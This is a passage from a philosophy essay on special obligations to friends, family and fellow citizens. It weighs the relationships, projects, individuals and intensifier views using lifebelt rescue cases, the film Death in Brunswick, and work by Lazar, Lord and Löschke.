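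Critics say this view also gets Hannah's reason wrong, because it implies that she saves Leo to stop the friendship from ending. If Leo were emigrating tomorrow and the two would never speak again, the friendship would end whatever she did, yet she would have just as much reason to throw him the lifebelt.

But the relationships view can say that the friendship explains why Leo's danger gives Hannah a special reason, and that she is trying to protect Leo rather than save the friendship. Scheffler's description of valuing already allows for this, since Hannah treats Leo's needs as reasons. Lange attributes a similar reply to Kolodny.

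Lazar (2016), in *The Justification of Associative Duties*, describes a case in which protecting a friend could end the friendship. Your best friend adores her father, who is involved in crimes that have put her life in danger and will do so again. If you tell the police, she may never forgive you. Lazar thinks you may owe it to her to take that risk. This is a serious problem for the common defence of special obligations, which says that friendships are good for people and could not exist without such obligations. A duty can hardly be justified by its role in sustaining a friendship if carrying it out will end that friendship.

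That defence has other odd results. If obligations came from the good that a relationship does, large groups would create very strong obligations. Suppose a close friendship is worth 1,000 units to each friend, and being fellow citizens is worth one unit to each of 10 million people. The country's total is 5,000 times the friendship's, but nobody owes a fellow citizen 5,000 times what they owe a friend. The defence would also require you to betray one friend if that would prevent someone else from committing two similar betrayals.

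Lazar therefore reverses the explanation and holds that special obligations are an appropriate response to the value of a relationship, not a means of producing it. In his analogy, someone who destroys a holy object removes it from the world and also desecrates it. Similarly, if Hannah threw the lifebelt to the stranger, Leo would die and she would also have betrayed him. This view explains why a father still has duties to a grown son who has cut him off and no longer wants anything from the relationship. It does not specify which responses are appropriate. Lazar thinks that love is not a duty, because it has to be freely given, but that protecting a friend often is. Each such claim needs its own defence, and a sceptic can still say that affection is a sufficient response.

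On Keller's own view, the individuals view, Hannah's obligation comes from Leo. He is a person, he matters in himself, and he is about to die. The friendship is only a background condition that allows these facts to give her reasons. This rightly makes Leo the source of the obligation, but the stranger is also a person who matters and is about to die. If somebody's value can give Hannah a reason only when they are her friend, then she has no reason to save the stranger even when Leo is safe on the pier beside her, which is plainly false. Keller could say that everybody's value gives her some reasons and that friendship allows it to give her more, but he would then have to explain what the additional reasons are, given that the same things are true of both swimmers.

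Errol Lord's *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* (2026) holds that everyone has a dignity that makes them lovable, but that each person has it in a particular way, as red things are all red but come in different shades. A woman who loves her husband for his wit is responding to his particular way of having this dignity. When he grows old and becomes irritable and secretive, he is still lovable because he still has it. On this account, Hannah can love what is distinctive about Leo without thinking him worth more than the stranger. But the stranger is lovable too, so the account doesn't yet explain why Hannah should save Leo. Lord accepts this and extends the account to explain partiality.

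### Turning up the volume

Lord's earlier *Justifying Partiality* (2016) argues that all three views contain part of the truth. Leo's danger gives everyone a reason to save him, and Hannah's friendship with him makes that reason stronger for her. Her projects help explain why the friendship has this effect. Lazar similarly calls a special relationship a "moral amplifier". Philosophers call this the intensifier view, and it resembles the magnifier model that Goodin rejected for states.

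In *Relationships as indirect intensifiers*, Löschke (2018) presents the view as a way to reconcile equal moral worth with special obligations. On this view, the two are compatible because Leo's life and the stranger's life give rise to the same kind of reasons. If the stranger's sister were also on the pier with a lifebelt, her reason to save the stranger would be the stronger one, and neither woman would have to think that the swimmer she had more reason to save was worth more.

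The view also explains why the same favour can be optional when a stranger asks for it and required when a friend does. Suppose someone who badly needs help moving house on Sunday asks Hannah. As an illustration, let her reason to help have a strength of 4 and her reason to keep the day for herself a strength of 5. If a stranger is asking, she may stay at home. If her friend Leo is asking, and friendship multiplies the reason to help by 1.5, its strength rises to 6 and she ought to go.

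Friendship can amplify only duties that already exist, however, and friends owe each other some things that we don't owe to everybody even in a weaker form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of loyalty. Hannah has no weak duty of loyalty to everyone that friendship could strengthen. A defender might break loyalty into parts, some of which do have general counterparts. We all have some reason to speak up when we hear a lie about a stranger, and more reason when the lie is about a friend. But Leo may also expect to hear from Hannah herself that she is getting married, and strangers don't have even a slight claim to that.

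Different relationships also involve different obligations. McKeever (2025), in *Friendship and Romantic Relationships*, considers how our obligations to romantic partners differ from our obligations to friends. Many couples owe each other sexual fidelity, which even the closest friends do not. This counts against the view that relationships only strengthen general reasons, since the obligations should then differ mostly in degree.

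The daughter whose aunt raised her is an even harder case, because she had few unmet needs whose importance her relationship with her father could magnify. If he wronged her, he did so by treating his being her father as unimportant. Lazar's account allows for this, because it counts a failure to respond to a relationship as a wrong in addition to any harm. But it does so only if being someone's father is a valuable relationship even when the father takes no part in it, a claim that is intuitive but harder to prove.

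Lazar uses the same additional wrong to explain how amplification works. Abandoning a drowning friend is worse than abandoning a drowning stranger because it is also a betrayal. But in that case friendship adds a reason instead of multiplying an existing one. The most plausible position seems to be that relationships both strengthen our general reasons to help people and create new ones. This fits what people owe their friends better than a pure intensifier view does, but it gives up part of the promised reconciliation, because the new reasons do not come from anything that friends and strangers share.

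### Hiding a body

In 2000 Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued that friendship can be morally dangerous, using the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Dave helps his friend Carl hide a body. Mustapha lunges at Carl and dies when he runs onto the fork Carl is holding. Dave wants to call the police, but Carl begs him not to, saying he could not cope with prison. So Dave, who works at a cemetery, opens a coffin in a fresh grave, stamps on the corpse inside to make room, and puts Mustapha in with it. The two friends then lie to Mustapha's wife and son.

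Cocking and Kennett concluded, much as Brogaard later did, that the claims of friendship are not moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in reply that this label matters less than whether Carl's plea gives Dave a genuine reason. If it does, Dave has to weigh that reason against what he owes the widow, whether or not we call it moral.

Daniel Koltonski argued in 2016 that Dave should let Carl decide and then act on Carl's judgement. Friends often defer to each other in this way, and they are right to. Someone may help a friend leave a marriage that she herself would have tried to save. But that friend will bear most of the consequences of her own decision, whereas many of the consequences of Carl's decision will fall on Mustapha's wife and son, who have not agreed to let him make it.

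Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, thinks that Dave may be morally required to help, but that the intensifier view cannot explain why. He imagines a politician who can give his unqualified children lucrative government jobs. If being their father magnified the politician's reason to benefit them, as friendship supposedly magnifies Dave's reason to help Carl, it should justify giving them the jobs too, since doing so is arguably less bad than what Dave does. Löschke had himself defended the intensifier view seven years earlier.

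Löschke's alternative starts from the idea that some acts, such as lying, are wrong even when they would do more good, but become permissible when enough is at stake. He argues that the point at which this happens, called the threshold, can differ from person to person. Dave has experienced Carl's decency for years and can reasonably judge that Carl does not deserve to have his life ruined by an accident. A stranger who knows only that Carl has killed a man cannot reasonably judge this. The politician's children face no comparable disaster, so he may not give them the jobs. If Carl had killed Mustapha deliberately and cruelly, Dave could no longer judge that Carl did not deserve prison, and ought to call the police.

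This gives sensible answers about the politician and the murderer, but it relies on friends to judge each other well, and years of affection can mislead as well as inform. It also makes the friendship matter mainly as a source of knowledge. Carl's former best friend, who now dislikes him but still thinks him a decent man, knows much the same about him as Dave does, yet it would be strange if he too were required to open the coffin. And Mustapha's wife may know just as well that her husband did not deserve a secret burial.

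Dave does seem to owe Carl a good deal. He should get out of bed, come to the nightclub, stay with Carl until the police arrive, find him a lawyer and tell the court what sort of man he is. Dave can help Carl in all these ways without lying to the widow. Lazar's case of the criminal father supports this, since it shows that a loyal friend sometimes does what the other person begs her not to do. If Carl still goes to prison, Dave may feel that he has failed him, which would make sense if his obligation to Carl was real but the widow's claim outweighed it.

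### Comrades in murder

Carl and Dave have a decent friendship in which one of them asks for something he shouldn't, whereas members of a death squad are brought together to kill, even if they are always kind to each other. If a member of the squad stood on Hannah's pier with one lifebelt while a fellow guard and an escaping prisoner were drowning, hardly anyone would think that months of murdering people together had given the guard the better claim to it.

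The projects view has the most difficulty supporting this conclusion, because the squad may be the centre of both men's lives. The relationships view does much better if it requires the relationship to have value. David Miller's condition that a tie must not "inherently involve injustice" rules out the squad. Alistair Macleod applies a similar test to voluntary acts, and thinks only morally permissible ones can create moral duties. On the individuals view, the guard is still a person whose life matters, so his comrade has a reason to pull him out, but the comrade has the same reason to save the prisoner. An intensifier view also needs Miller's condition, because otherwise comradeship in murder would wrongly strengthen the guard's claim.

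The word "inherently" matters because two guards in a death squad may also be childhood friends. Their friendship began before the squad existed and does not depend on it, so one might still owe it to the other to write to his mother. He would not owe him help with a killing, since that would serve the squad. Scheffler's argument gives the same result, because there is good reason to value a childhood friendship but none to value belonging to a death squad.

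### From friends to patients and citizens

Philosophers built most of these accounts with friends and families in mind. McKeever's chapter appears in *The Ethics of Relationships* (2025), a collection that examines many other kinds of relationship, including their dark sides. In another chapter, *Sharing Our Lives with Other Species*, Jeske (2025) argues that what is valuable in human friendship recurs in new ways between people and their companion animals. A dog cannot promise or negotiate, so if its owner owes it special care, that obligation cannot rest on an agreement between them. The relationships view can easily allow for this if a shared life is enough to make a relationship valuable.

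Doctors and patients often have no shared life, and a surgeon hardly counts a new patient among her ground projects, so the projects view does little to explain her obligation to him. The individuals view describes her attention well, since she should be thinking about him and not about their relationship, but it does not explain why she should put him before an equally sick man across town. The intensifier view fits much of her work, because everybody has some reason to help the sick and her responsibility for this patient could strengthen that reason. Its defenders still need to explain why a relationship that began ten minutes ago would strengthen it.

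The inequality of the relationship may be part of the explanation. *Ethics of Parasocial Relationships* (2025) is about celebrities and their fans, who may feel close to someone who has never heard of them. It argues that this imbalance creates responsibilities on both sides, and that similar imbalances exist in many other relationships, especially where one person has power over another. A surgeon's power over her patient gives her reason to be especially careful with him, even if nothing like friendship develops. But this explanation brings the account close to Goodin's reductionist theory of vulnerability.

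Lazar extends his own account to citizens. He thinks citizens of a liberal state are related by continuing to do justice to one another through institutions they maintain together. He considers this a great achievement, because so many people obstruct it, deliberately or not, and he thinks it deserves a response from those who take part. On this account, citizens have a reason to support their courts and pay their taxes even if they don't know or like each other. The account applies better to Luiza in Leeds than to Tom in Spain, because she helps to pay for British institutions. It explains little of what people owe their compatriots under a dictatorship, where they may have suffered a great deal together but have had no chance to do justice through the state.

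Even in a good state, the tie between citizens is probably too weak to support much priority. If fellow citizenship made the Gothenburg teacher's reason to help a poor Swede twice as strong, she should still send her money to Rwanda whenever it would do more than twice as much good there. Amplifying reasons also fails to explain why Sweden may tax or conscript its own citizens but not those of other countries, as Goodin argued against the magnifier model. Lazar's account explains this better, because people who maintain institutions together can ask one another to bear the burdens.
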